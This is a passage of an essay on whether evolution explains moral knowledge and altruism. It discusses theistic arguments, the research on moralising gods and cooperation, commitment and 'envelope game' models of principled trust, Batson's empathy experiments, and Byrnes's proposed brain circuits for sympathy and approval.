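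Someone might reply that selection gave us general intelligence and that moral knowledge came as a by-product. According to a review of *From Morality to Metaphysics*, Ritchie answers this objection in the book. He argues that if our moral beliefs serve survival and reproduction, even indirectly, they should tell us to value the weak only as far as doing so serves those ends, yet we think the weak matter for their own sake. If the beliefs don't serve survival, evolution gives us no reason to think they are accurate. This argument overlooks the possibility that people reasoned their way to some moral truths. But that possibility would still face Kitcher's objection to realists that nobody has explained how reflection could detect a moral fact.

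Theism does seem to need less luck here, as Wielenberg himself has allowed, according to Moral Apologetics' *Sweeping Contingency Under the Rug (Part 4)*. How much that matters depends on how likely you thought God was to begin with. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of our having a fair amount of moral knowledge is 0.9 if God exists and 0.1 if naturalism is true. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now be 90 per cent confident in God. But someone who had given God a 1 per cent chance should rise only to

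(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8%

Crummett and Swenson accept that naturalism may have other advantages that outweigh this one.

Our patchy knowledge of right and wrong is evidence on the other side, because it is odd if God wanted us to have that knowledge. Moral Apologetics' *Moral Hide-and-Seek* reports that people often reply to the argument by asking why morality isn't clearer. For thousands of years, most people who thought about slavery accepted it, including many who prayed for guidance. If that acceptance is three times as likely on naturalism as on theism, the nine-to-one advantage in the example shrinks to three to one. Theists can answer that God wanted people to work things out freely. The philosopher Richard Swinburne thinks God gave us moral awareness so that we could choose between good and evil. But the more error God is willing to allow, the less reason his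 existence gives us to expect our own moral beliefs to be correct.

All of this concerns naturalists who are also moral realists. In *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, Bogardus thinks they must give up realism, accept a kind of rational insight that fits badly with naturalism, or stop being naturalists. Many would happily give up realism. If "right" refers to what we would value after hearing all the facts and arguments, as Yudkowsky roughly holds, it is no accident that our moral beliefs are often near the truth.

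Crummett and Swenson give an example that makes this response harder to accept. On another planet, people use moral words almost exactly as we do, except that they say it is right to enslave the left-handed for even a tiny benefit to everyone else. Yudkowsky would presumably have to say of them, as he does of the Pebblesorters, that they don't really disagree with us. That is easy to accept about heaps of pebbles, but much harder about these aliens. Most of us would think they were making a terrible mistake, and would tell them so. A naturalist can insist that we would only be opposing them, not disagreeing with them. This may be true, but it would feel like a disagreement to both sides.

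These arguments rely mainly on the problems with rival accounts. The philosopher Felix Timmermann, reviewing Ritchie's book, sums up this strategy as "the secularist's vices are God's virtues", though he considers it legitimate. The strategy would show that God exists only if every other account of moral knowledge failed, and at least one opponent of naturalism thinks moral knowledge can be explained without God.

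### Nagel's purposes without a designer

Sharon Street argues that moral realism fits badly with what we know about evolution, so she rejects realism. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), the philosopher Thomas Nagel, an atheist, agrees that they fit badly. But he is more confident that some things really are good or bad than he is in the usual evolutionary account, so he concludes that the account must be incomplete.

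Nagel's main example is pain. We hate pain, and natural selection can explain why, since animals that didn't mind injury would soon die. But Nagel thinks we also recognise that pain is bad, and that this gives us a reason to relieve it, in other people as well as in ourselves. If he is right, people sometimes act as they do because they have recognised what is valuable. Physical and evolutionary explanations make no reference to value, so it is hard to see how physics and natural selection alone could have produced creatures able to respond to it.

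Nagel doesn't want to explain morality by appealing to a designer, because he thinks the natural order should be intelligible without reference to anything outside it. He suggests that, besides the familiar laws of physics, there may be laws that make some developments more likely because they lead to things such as life, consciousness and the recognition of value. Nature would then have purposes that nobody intended, which is roughly how Aristotle thought of it.

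A naturalist can doubt the example, because the pain is enough to explain why you pull your hand off a hot stove, and adding that the pain is objectively bad explains nothing more. Nagel could answer that this leaves out the judgement that a stranger's pain matters too. But sympathy and upbringing might explain that judgement, and only someone who was already a realist would find that explanation incomplete.

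A second difficulty is that Nagel doesn't state any of these laws or say what we would observe if they held. Life existed on Earth for over three billion years before anyone recognised value, which seems slow if the universe is biased towards that result. In his review of the book, the philosopher Elliott Sober objects to the idea that a remarkable fact must have been likely all along. Each of us exists because thousands of couples happened to meet, and nobody looks for a law that favoured the result. Angus Ritchie, arguing from the opposite side, rejects the view that things can come about just because it is good that they should, and thinks that a purpose in nature has to be somebody's purpose.

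Nagel presents his laws as a direction for research, not a finished theory. His book is useful here because it separates two claims that people often conflate: that natural selection doesn't explain moral knowledge, and that God does.

### Whether belief in punishing gods made people cooperate

Belief in gods may have changed how people behave, whether or not there are any gods. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan, in *Big Gods* (2013), argues that this belief helped make large societies possible. Gossip doesn't spread far enough to keep people honest in a city of strangers. But people who think a god is watching and will punish them may behave honestly even when no human can catch them. Groups with such beliefs could therefore grow, trade more safely and absorb or defeat their neighbours, and their beliefs spread with them. Norenzayan thinks courts and police can later do the same job, which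 is how he explains why people in some very secular countries are very honest.

He and Azim Shariff had earlier found that people shared more money with a stranger after unscrambling sentences containing words such as "divine". On average they gave $4.22 out of $10, compared with $1.84 without the religious words. But when other psychologists repeated the experiment with several hundred people, they found no effect.

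Better evidence comes from Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues, who reported in 2016 on 591 people in eight communities, from Fiji and Vanuatu to Siberia and Tanzania. Each player had thirty coins, two cups and a die with two colours. In one game, one cup was for the player and the other was for a distant stranger of the same religion. For each coin, the player silently picked a cup and rolled the die. One colour meant putting the coin in the chosen cup, and the second colour meant using the other cup. Nobody else knew which cup the player had picked, so nobody could catch a cheat, but honest players would put about fifteen coins in each cup on average. Players who thought their god knew people's thoughts and punished wrongdoing gave more to the distant stranger.

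The researchers couldn't assign people their beliefs, so something else about the players might explain the difference. Because the strangers shared the players' religion, this game doesn't show that watchful gods make people fair to outsiders.

Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues used historical evidence to test whether moralising gods or large societies came first. In a 2019 analysis in *Nature* of 414 societies over the past ten thousand years, they concluded that gods who punish wrongdoing usually appeared after a society had become large and complex, often at around a million people. If so, such gods couldn't have caused the growth, though they might have helped to hold large societies together.

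Bret Beheim and colleagues then found that 61 per cent of the entries on moralising gods were blank. Whitehouse's team had treated the blanks as evidence that a society had no such gods. Most of the blanks came from smaller societies, many of which left little or no writing, so we often have no record of what their members believed. When Beheim's team used only the known entries, the order reversed and the gods came before complexity. Whitehouse and his colleagues retracted the paper in 2021. They later published a new analysis with more data and a different treatment of the gaps, and again found that complexity came first. Using the same database, Peter Turchin and colleagues concluded that warfare had encouraged both large societies and moralising religion.

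The new analysis deserves more weight than the retracted one, but it still depends on what historians infer about people who left few records. The experiments so far support the idea that belief in a watchful god makes people somewhat fairer to distant fellow believers. The evidence that such beliefs made large societies possible is much weaker.

If Norenzayan is right after all, that might seem bad for religion. Crummett and Swenson borrow a case from Daniel Korman and Dustin Locke that shows why. Neora, who believes in an all-powerful god, learns that she lives in a computer simulation and that its designers gave everyone this belief because their simulations broke down without it. If she also thinks that no god had anything to do with their decision, she can hardly go on believing as before. But Crummett and Swenson point out that she might keep her belief if she thought God had arranged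 for the designers to give it to her. A believer can say the same about history, and hold that God let people find him through their need to trust one another. If Whitehouse is right and the large societies came first, the believer can say that God used some other cause, while an atheist can say that belief in a watchful god was useful to kings.

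## Whether evolved kindness is disguised self-interest

A believer who shares his coins only because a god might punish him is being prudent. Many people suspect that all kindness is like this. Evolution can seem to prove them right, because selection keeps whatever helps genes spread, and it seems to follow that any kindness it produced must somehow serve the kind person. The philosopher Stich (2006) quotes the biologist Michael Ghiselin on this suspicion in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*: "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed."

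The argument that evolved kindness is disguised self-interest confuses why a trait evolved with what its owner wants, but pointing this out shows only that unselfish motives are possible. A cynic can reply that selection should have favored a mind that helps only when it benefits from helping, since it would get the same benefits as an unselfish mind without the losses. Several researchers have argued that such a mind would do worse.

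### Why sincere feeling can pay

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank made the best-known case that selection can favour passions that make people act against their own interests, because those passions commit people to a course of action. According to Prospect's *Virtue is a grace*, the book opens with some of the Hatfields massacring members of the McCoy family and ruining themselves by doing so. As Collins (2012) summarises Frank's argument in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, guilt holds people back from cheating when a cool calculation favours it, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when doing so does them more harm than good.

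In one of Frank's examples, a thief is thinking of stealing a briefcase worth $200. To get it back, the owner would have to spend a day in court and lose $300 in earnings. A rational owner would let it go, and a thief who knows this will take it. But if the thief knows that the owner would be angry enough to go to court anyway, he will leave the briefcase alone, so the owner's temper lets him keep it without losing any earnings.

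Honesty can work in the same way. Suppose a cook and a manager want to open a restaurant together, and each could steal from the business without any risk of discovery. A promise not to steal is worthless from someone who steals whenever it is safe. Someone who would feel too guilty to steal is worth having as a partner, so she gets to open the restaurant, though she gives up what she could have stolen. A calculating person can't get the same benefit by resolving to be honest, because once he is alone with the till, he will calculate that he should take the money. Baumard and colleagues later made a similar argument for preferring principled Ann to calculating Bob.

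### Why fakers don't take over

As with Ann and Bob, this depends on other people being able to tell the difference. Frank expected some cheats to survive alongside honest people, and a small example shows why.

Suppose two honest partners earn 4 each, two cheats earn 2 each, and in a mixed pair the cheat earns 6 and the honest person earns nothing. If nobody can tell who is who, cheats always do better and honesty disappears. Now suppose anyone can pay 1 to find out whether a possible partner is honest. An honest person who pays can find an honest partner and end up with 3. One who doesn't pay earns, on average, 4 multiplied by the share of honest people in the population, so checking is worthwhile only if that share is below three-quarters. Below that level, honest people check, pair off and earn 3, while the cheats are left with one another and earn 2, so honesty spreads. Once the share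 rises above three-quarters, honest people stop checking and the cheats do well again. The population therefore settles at about three honest people to every cheat.

There is some evidence that people can spot a cheat, though not very well. In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, raters guessed whether strangers would split a prize or try to take it all. They were right more often than not, and needed only three or four seconds for each player. But they also expected men to be less cooperative than women, which is true of young adults on television shows with the same rules, so some of their success may have come from stereotypes. Burton-Chellew and West (2012) studied one of these shows, *Golden Balls*, in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*. Contestants cooperated less with people who had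 told one particular kind of lie earlier in the game, but didn't treat other liars any differently. They also cooperated less when more money was at stake, which would be surprising if most of them had feelings that ruled out cheating.

The philosophers Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel think Frank misdescribed what emotions do. In *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004), they argue that emotions can't commit anyone to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. If the payoffs include everything a player cares about, and guilt makes stealing unattractive to the cook, then she is instead in an assurance game, where each player is glad to cooperate if the other will. On their account, emotions help people settle which game they are playing. This changes Frank's theory a good deal but keeps his main idea, that feelings can make cooperation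 possible where it would otherwise fail.

A more serious worry is that selection could favour people who really are in love, and show all the outward signs, but fall out of love when someone better comes along. Frank has to assume that evolution can't produce such people. A later model uses a weaker assumption instead.

### The envelope game

You will probably think better of a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper for you than of one who first asks how many pages it has. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak built a game to explain why in *Cooperate without looking* (2015). It has two players, whom we can call the helper and the partner, and each round goes as follows.

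1. Chance determines how much the helper would gain by cheating this time, and the answer goes into a sealed envelope. The temptation is usually low but occasionally high.
2. The helper decides whether to open the envelope.
3. The helper cooperates or cheats.
4. The partner, who has seen both whether she looked and what she did, either ends the relationship or stays. If he stays, there may be another round.

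Hoffman and colleagues state their results in symbols, and the numbers here are an illustration that meets their conditions. (Some of these letters had other meanings in Hamilton's rule.)

| Quantity | Symbol | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helper's gain from cooperating | *a* | 1 |
| Partner's gain when she cooperates | *b* | 1 |
| Helper's gain from cheating when the temptation is low | *c*ₗ | 2 |
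| Helper's gain from cheating when it is high | *c*ₕ | 20 |
| Partner's result when she cheats | *d* | −10 |
| Chance that the temptation is low | *p* | 0.9 |
| Chance of another round if the partner stays | *w* | 0.8 |

Cheating always brings the helper more in that round than cooperating. It also hurts the partner so much that he would rather have no relationship than one with a helper who cheats only when the temptation is high. In symbols, *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* < 0, and here the left side is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1.

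Suppose the partner leaves any helper who opens the envelope or cheats. A helper who never looks and always cooperates will play 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 rounds on average and earn 5. If she cheats, she gets one temptation and the relationship is over. On average that temptation is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8. She can't wait for a big one, because the partner leaves as soon as she looks. So cooperating without looking is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, when

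*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *p* *c*ₗ + (1 − *p*) *c*ₕ

which holds here because 5 is more than 3.8.

Now suppose the partner doesn't mind looking and leaves only if she cheats. A helper who has looked will always cooperate only if the relationship is worth more to her than the biggest temptation:

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *c*ₕ

In the example it isn't, since 5 is far less than 20. Her best plan is then to open every envelope, cooperate while the temptation is 2, and take the 20 when it comes. This earns her about 10.4 on average, twice what a principled helper gets, while her partner loses about 0.4. So he has good reason to care whether she looks, even though looking doesn't itself harm him.

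Principles matter only for relationships of middling value. With these payoffs, if the chance of another round is below about 74 per cent, even a helper who never looks does better by cheating. If it is above 95 per cent, the relationship is worth more to her than any temptation, so her partner can let her look.

Nobody has to do these calculations, because evolution or imitation can spread the more successful strategies. Hoffman and colleagues simulated this process, and some populations came to cooperate without looking. Others ended up with helpers who always cheat and partners who always leave, which is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs.

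### One meeting instead of many

The equilibrium in the repeated game holds only if a helper who has once looked cheats from then on, even when the temptation is low, and real people don't behave like that. Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, removed this problem by having the players meet only once. The partner sees whether the helper looked in the envelope and decides whether to deal with her. If he refuses, both get nothing. If he accepts, she cooperates or cheats.

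In their simulations, each player got 4 if the helper cooperated. If she cheated, either she got 1 and her partner lost 2, or she got 5 and he lost 10, depending on the envelope. Suppose the low figure comes up 40 per cent of the time. A helper who has looked will cheat whenever she can get 5, so her partner can expect 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 10 = −4.4. He therefore refuses, and she gets nothing. A helper who hasn't looked would get 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4 on average by cheating, which is less than the 4 she gets by cooperating, so her partner can count on her to cooperate.

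In general, helpers cooperate without looking when

(*c*ₕ − *a*)/(*c*ₕ − *c*ₗ) ≤ *p* < −*d*ₕ/(*b* − *d*ₕ)

where *d*ₕ is the partner's result when the helper gives in to a high temptation. With these payoffs, *p* has to be between 25 and about 71 per cent. Below that range, a helper who hasn't looked would cheat anyway, so nobody deals with her. Above it, the partner puts up with an opportunist because she will usually find it in her interest to cooperate.

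Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which, at first, every helper cheated and every partner refused. When *p* was 40 per cent, the helpers soon learned to cooperate without looking, and the partners learned to trust them. Trust developed even though there was none at the start, whereas a lone tit-for-tat player among cheats only loses.

### What the models explain about principles

Wallace could not see how the usefulness of truth would make people treat it as sacred. The envelope game suggests an answer. A person who feels that it would be shameful even to ask what she would lose by being honest doesn't open the envelope, and others trust her more for it. Harvard Gazette (2015) quotes Hoffman as saying that people care "whether or not you're principled".

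This fits the fact that people resent a friend who repays a favour at once, though they are happy for a stranger to do it, and that asking for a prenuptial agreement can damage an engagement. People also think better of someone who returns a lost wallet without hesitating than of someone who pauses first, just as they condemned the hospital administrator who agonised before saving the boy. In 2016, Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested the idea by letting participants help someone with money, with or without first checking what it would cost them. More of them helped without checking when others could see how they decided, so not checking is partly for show. But it is also an honest sign of trustworthiness, because those who helped without checking were more trustworthy in a later game.

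Other evidence is weaker. Hoffman and colleagues cite experiments in which people cooperated more when they had to decide quickly, which suggests that generosity was their first impulse. But *Rethinking spontaneous giving* reports that extreme time pressure makes people more selfish. And when 21 laboratories repeated one of the original experiments in 2017, they found almost no difference in cooperation once they counted everyone who took part.

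Both models assume that you can't look while appearing not to. Hilbe and colleagues point out that this is a weaker assumption than Frank's, which is that nobody can imitate a committed person and then cheat when it benefits them. It is also fairly realistic, since people who are weighing something up tend to ask questions and hesitate. But the one-shot version also needs the envelope to stay shut after the partner has agreed to the deal, and in life people often learn how large a temptation is without trying to. A soldier who sees a grenade land beside his friends knows exactly what he would lose by saving them. The helper in the one-shot game cooperates because it benefits her on average, and she would cheat if she accidentally saw a 5. So the envelope game is better at explaining why people refuse to calculate than why some knowingly sacrifice themselves, and Frank's theory may still be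 needed to explain the sacrifice.

The models also do not favour good principles over bad ones. Hoffman and colleagues describe anger as "punishing without looking", a description that would also fit the Hatfields' anger in their feud. They also suggest that taboos such as the ban on euthanasia may be bad for society, because the people who uphold them gain trust while the harm falls on others.

Finally, refusing to consider how much you would sacrifice by helping someone isn't the same as caring about them. Hoffman and colleagues think the model shows how "authentic altruism" is possible, since people who attend only to the good of others earn trust whose benefits can outweigh even the risk of martyrdom. That is plausible, but a shrewd person could also decide once, for selfish reasons, never to consider the sacrifice, and she would do just as well if she could keep to it. The models undermine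 the claim that selection must favour calculation, but they don't show what people who don't calculate ultimately want.

### The loving parent and the comfort-seeking parent

In *Unto Others* (1998), Sober and Wilson, who defend group selection, asked whether evolved kindness is disguised self-interest. They concentrated on parents because parental care evolves easily without group selection. One mother might want her child to be well as an end in itself. Another might want only pleasure and freedom from pain, but feel good when her child does well and bad when it does badly. Both will get up at night to care for the child. Sober and Wilson asked which kind of mind selection was more likely to have produced. They saw no reason to think that the loving mother's mind would have been less likely to have been available for selection to act on, or would have used more energy, so they compared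 how reliably each mother would look after her child.

They thought the comfort-seeker had more ways to fail. Every time she believes her child is ill, the belief has to cause distress, and the distress has to outweigh the pleasure of ice cream or a massage. Stich replies that fear works the same way. We could have evolved a direct desire to get away from danger, but we evolved fear instead, and we fear a tiger more than a stubbed toe.

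Sober and Wilson also argued that a parent with both motives would be more reliable than one with only the desire for comfort. If each motive fails one time in ten, independently of the other, both will fail only one time in a hundred. Stich answers that backup systems have disadvantages and often don't evolve. Humans, for example, have no second heart to take over when the first is damaged.

Their best argument is about learning. The comfort-seeking mother helps her baby because she believes that helping will make her feel better. If she feels worse than ever after weeks of broken nights, and she learns from experience, she should lose interest in the baby. The loving mother can also learn that helping doesn't make her feel better and still carry on, because her desire to help never depended on how she felt.

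Stich thinks this is a powerful argument, but that an egoist can answer it. Some states in our minds work like beliefs but don't respond to evidence. For example, people follow rules of grammar that they can't state, and if they adopt a mistaken theory of those rules, they go on speaking as before. Stich calls such states "sub-doxastic", meaning below the level of belief. Suppose a mother's brain contained a fixed assumption of this kind that she will feel bad unless she helps her child. She would help as dependably as the loving mother, while wanting only her own comfort. Stich claims only that Sober and Wilson haven't ruled this out, not that parents are like this.

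His reply may not go far enough. The fixed assumption keeps the mother wanting to help, but it doesn't stop her from wanting easier relief. If a sedative or a night in a hotel would end her distress sooner, she has good reason to choose it, while a loving mother doesn't. To make her as reliable as the loving mother, selection would have to add a second fixed assumption, that nothing except helping will work, and perhaps several more. It could have, but making her want the child to be well looks like a simpler way to get the same result.

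Armin Schulz also defends Sober and Wilson. In *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism* (2011), he argues that some of Stich's objections rest on a confusion and that the others are too weak to support all of Stich's conclusions. In 2016 he added his own argument that a creature that helps only for selfish reasons often has more to work out before it acts, and so uses more time and effort. All these arguments are about what selection would probably have done, so they can make it more or less likely that altruism exists, but they can't show that it does.

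### Batson's experiments

The psychologist Daniel Batson tried to find out by experiment whether evolved kindness is disguised self-interest. He thinks that concern for strangers grew out of parental care, which in humans is flexible enough to extend even to pets. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) explains that if he is right, we should feel most for strangers who resemble our children rather than ourselves. He and his colleagues had women at a university read about someone who needed help. The women felt less concern for a fellow student than for a child, a dog or a puppy in the same condition.

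Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, use an everyday example to explain how to find out what such feelings make people want. Suzie, who loves music, is suddenly very attentive to a rich colleague, and he wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. Then her father sends her two tickets, so she no longer needs her colleague to get to the concert, and she invites somebody else. This shows that she was after the concert. Similarly, someone who helps only to relieve her own distress should stop helping when she can relieve it more easily by walking away.

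In an experiment published in 1981, Batson and his colleagues had 44 women watch another student, Elaine, on what they took to be live video. Elaine was apparently receiving electric shocks during a memory task and finding them very painful. The experimenter then asked each woman whether she would take Elaine's place. Some of the women had been told that they would see only the first two of ten trials, so they could refuse and leave. The others knew that they would have to watch all ten. To vary how much empathy the women felt, the researchers told half of them that Elaine's values and interests were like their own and half that they were very different. These are the numbers who offered to take the shocks:

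| | Could leave after two trials | Had to watch all ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elaine seemed different from her | 2 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Elaine seemed similar to her | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

When Elaine seemed different, most women helped only if they would otherwise have to keep watching, as you would expect if they wanted to spare themselves. When she seemed similar, nearly all of them helped even though they could have left. The groups were tiny, but according to In-Mind's *Altruism*, researchers have run more than half a dozen such experiments, with consistent results.

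Sober and Wilson thought the experiments left the question open, which is partly why they turned to evolution. Batson objected in a commentary also called *Unto Others* (2000). He wrote that experiments had already ruled out every egoistic explanation they offered, and that he knew of no plausible one that remained.

### What is left for the egoist

Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) listed the selfish aims that Batson and his colleagues had tested, including escape from distress and the avoidance of disapproval, guilt and shame, and called it especially impressive that his hypothesis had survived. But they suggested another explanation, that when we feel empathy we see part of ourselves in the other person, so helping her partly helps us. In their studies, this sense of oneness predicted who would help, and empathy added little. Batson's group ran its own tests and found no such effect.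 Even if Cialdini and colleagues are right, "selfish" is a strange word for this motive, because a woman who takes Elaine's place out of a sense of oneness still gets the shocks herself.

Another suggestion is that walking away doesn't let an empathic person escape, because she expects to go on thinking about Elaine. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by leading some participants to believe that they would soon forget the sufferer's story. Among participants who felt a lot of empathy, those who expected to forget the story were as willing to help as those who expected to remember it.

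Most of the early experiments were small, but in 2018 William McAuliffe and colleagues reported a much larger one, run online to a plan they had published in advance. Participants who felt more concern for a distressed person wrote her better messages of support, and neither their own distress nor any sense of oneness explained this. Asking people to imagine how the other person felt, a standard method for increasing concern, did not clearly increase it, whereas asking them to stay objective reduced it. Many older experiments had compared these two instructions, so they may have shown what happens when people suppress their concern, not when they feel more of it than usual. If anything, this suggests that people normally respond to someone in trouble with concern.

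In *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism* (2013), Stich still argued that it is "far from clear that psychological altruism exists". Experiments can rule out selfish aims only one at a time, and a defender of egoism can always propose another. For example, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade may be trying to avoid the guilt of surviving. But each new proposal has to explain why people keep helping when they could satisfy the supposed selfish aim more easily in another way. The better it explains this, the harder it becomes to say how the person differs from someone who simply wants to help.

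The cynic has a stronger case about how often people act from such concern. Nine of the eleven women who saw Elaine as different from themselves and were free to leave let her take the remaining shocks.

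## How genes could build moral motives into a brain that learns

Selection might favour a mother who wants her child to be well over one who wants only her own comfort, but only if genes can build such a mother, and it isn't obvious how they could. Suppose a teacher phones the adoptive mother to say that her daughter has been crying, and the mother is upset at once. Only a pattern of sound has reached her brain, and it upsets her because she knows English, what a school is, and which child the teacher means. She learned all of that after she was born, so no gene can refer to it.

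In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Steven Byrnes compares what a brain learns to a vast table of unlabeled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Some pattern in a mother's brain stands for her daughter and another for fairness, but nothing labels them, and they would be different patterns in someone else's brain. A gene therefore can't contain the instruction "feel bad when your daughter cries".

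### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex and the amygdala, starts with almost no knowledge and builds its concepts from experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows a plan set by the genes. It contains innate drives, which make pain bad and eating good when you are hungry. Together these drives act as the brain's reward function, which scores outcomes and so shapes what you come to want.

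A reward in this sense is a signal inside the brain, and it can be positive or negative. Eating cheese causes rewards in the brain of a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself is not a reward. If a concept is active just before a positive reward arrives, the animal starts to find that concept attractive for its own sake, and Byrnes calls the result a desire. If the rewards stop coming, the desire fades. So genes don't have to specify what we should want, as long as they can make rewards arrive at the right moments. But the steering part of the brain has to detect those moments, which is difficult when they depend on something it can't interpret, such as a phone call.

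It can recognise a few things without learning. Byrnes thinks it has crude detectors for scuttling spiders, for example, and for human faces and voices. But *Social drives 1* (2025) uses the spider to show that a detector that responds only to what is in front of you isn't enough. Suppose your brain punished you only while a big spider was in view. You could shut your eyes and feel better, and in time you would learn that a spider you can't see is nothing to worry about. Genes can't build a detector for hidden spiders, because the detector would have nothing to respond to.

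Byrnes's solution is a second kind of learning that feeds into the drives themselves. Whenever the spider detector fires, small groups of neurons learn which thoughts were present, such as the word "spider" or the dark corner of the basement. Those thoughts can then set off the same alarm and negative reward. Just believing that there is a spider behind you is then unpleasant, even with your eyes shut. Social rewards can work like this too. If you are sitting by yourself and realise that a puzzling remark someone made an hour ago was a compliment, you get the reward at that moment.

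For this to work, the brain has to learn from the right thoughts. Someone who is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears shouldn't end up afraid of Taylor Swift. Byrnes points out that the steering part also pulls the person's attention to the spider, so they are thinking about it by the time the learning happens.

### Turning another person's feelings into a reward

The steering part still needs information about what someone else is feeling. In Byrnes's proposal, it gets this from predictors that the brain has trained on the person's own feelings. Suppose you are about to talk to a colleague called Zoe.

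1. Over the years, whenever you were tense and noticed it, a predictor in your brain learned that the concept of tension goes with real tension in your body.
2. You see Zoe's face. Your face detector switches on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of another person", and for a fraction of a second this signal turns your attention away from your own body.
3. Zoe looks tense, so the concept of tension becomes active in your mind, and the predictor responds as if you were tense.
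4. Because the "another person" signal is on, the steering part treats this response as information about Zoe. The predictor also stops learning for that moment, so it doesn't find out that you were not tense at all.
5. The steering part turns Zoe's apparent pleasure or displeasure into a reward for you. The size of the reward depends on how much seems to be at stake with her, and its sign depends on whether she seems to be a friend or an enemy.

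Byrnes gives no formula for the last step, but a rough version would be

reward = friendliness × importance × the other person's pleasure

Suppose friendliness is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, and someone's displeasure counts as −2. If your neighbour has an importance of 1 and your boss has an importance of 3, and you like them both, your neighbour's displeasure gives you −2 and your boss's gives you −6. If you hated your boss, their displeasure would give you +6.

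The circuit fires most strongly when somebody looks you in the eye or speaks to you, and that person is usually thinking about you then. So you come to want people to be pleased with you, as well as pleased in general. Byrnes derives four kinds of reward from this one circuit.

| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Friend** | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to like and admire you |
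| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight with them |

Much of this is hypothesis. Byrnes is very confident about the two parts of the brain, the innate detectors and the predictors, and fairly confident that brains read other people's feelings in roughly this way. He calls the specific circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has found the neurons that would signal "another person", "friend" or "enemy". He guesses they are among the many small clusters in the hypothalamus, and suggests looking for them by finding the face detector and tracing its outputs. Even the parts he is very confident about are open to dispute, since psychologists such as Cosmides and Tooby think evolution built much more specialised machinery into the mind, which would give genes more ways to shape motives.

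### Keeping a norm when nobody is watching

One night the adoptive mother hears her daughter call out and thinks of pretending to be asleep. Approval, like fear of spiders, responds to thoughts. When she pictures what her closest friend would say, she feels a faint version of the shame she would feel if the friend were standing in the doorway, even though she is certain that the friend won't find out. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside and feeling nervous even though you are sure it is trapped. He thinks that most people imagine themselves through other people's eyes many times a day without noticing, and that this strongly affects which of their desires they are proud of.

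Adam Smith described something very similar in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He argued that we learn to judge our own conduct by seeing how others judge it, and then by imagining how an impartial spectator would. Smith observed that a humane European who heard that an earthquake had swallowed China would sleep soundly that night, but would lie awake if he expected to lose his little finger the next day. Yet the same man would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those people to save the finger. Smith thought sympathy was too weak to explain this, and that the spectator within the man restrains him.

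Smith's spectator is fair and well informed, which real friends often aren't. He wrote that people want "not only to be loved, but to be lovely", meaning that they want to deserve approval as well as get it. Byrnes's approval reward comes from the imagined reactions of particular people who matter to us, and those people might admire honesty or just a style of clothing. This explains well why thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds. It explains less well why John Woolman spent years speaking against slavery to his fellow Quakers, many of whom didn't want to hear it. Byrnes could answer that Woolman cared more about God's approval, and that he also felt sympathy for enslaved people. That may be true, but we could explain almost anything a person does by supposing some imagined admirer.

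Approval also doesn't by itself explain why people punish others. A woman who wants her friends to think she is honest has a reason to tell the truth, but it's less clear why she should get angry with a stranger who lies. Her friends will admire her anger only if they take it as a sign that she values honesty, and they can learn to see it that way only where people already get angry with liars. So approval could keep punishment going but couldn't have started it. Sympathy for victims might have started the punishment of harmful acts, but it doesn't explain why people also punish harmless ones, as when they mock someone for wearing the wrong clothes.

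Byrnes accepts the point and suggests that punishment began with ordinary conflicts. If one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi, each threatens to spoil the other's evening, so each begins to see the other as slightly an enemy and gets angry. People soon notice that someone who gets angry at an act usually dislikes it. Getting angry with a liar then shows that you dislike lying, and people who value honesty will approve. This would work, but the whole explanation depends on a clash of wishes making a friend seem like an enemy, and Byrnes says he hasn't worked out how that happens.

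### The motive to look away

Sympathy makes a friend's suffering unpleasant for you, and you can end the unpleasantness by helping or by no longer thinking about the suffering. Shutting your eyes won't be enough, for the same reason as with the spider, but going out and thinking about something else may be. Byrnes lists other ways to switch sympathy off. You can come to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as not really a person, or you can persuade yourself that he is doing fine. Each of these beliefs brings relief, so people have a motive to adopt them. Slaveholders who said that God meant Africans to be slaves may have been trying to avoid feeling sympathy as well as to protect their property.

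Byrnes asks why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. He thinks part of the answer is approval, because seeing yourself as compassionate is pleasant. Anxiety can also hold your attention on the problem whether you like it or not. He thinks love is a separate drive.

The desire for approval also limits what people do out of sympathy. If you only wanted your unhappy friend to feel better, you would have some reason to slip a happiness drug into her drink. Most people would be appalled at the idea. According to Byrnes, this is mainly because they can imagine what she and everyone else would think of them. People seem to need both sympathy and the desire for approval to behave decently, whether or not these motives count as altruistic.

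### Whether empathy comes free with a learning brain

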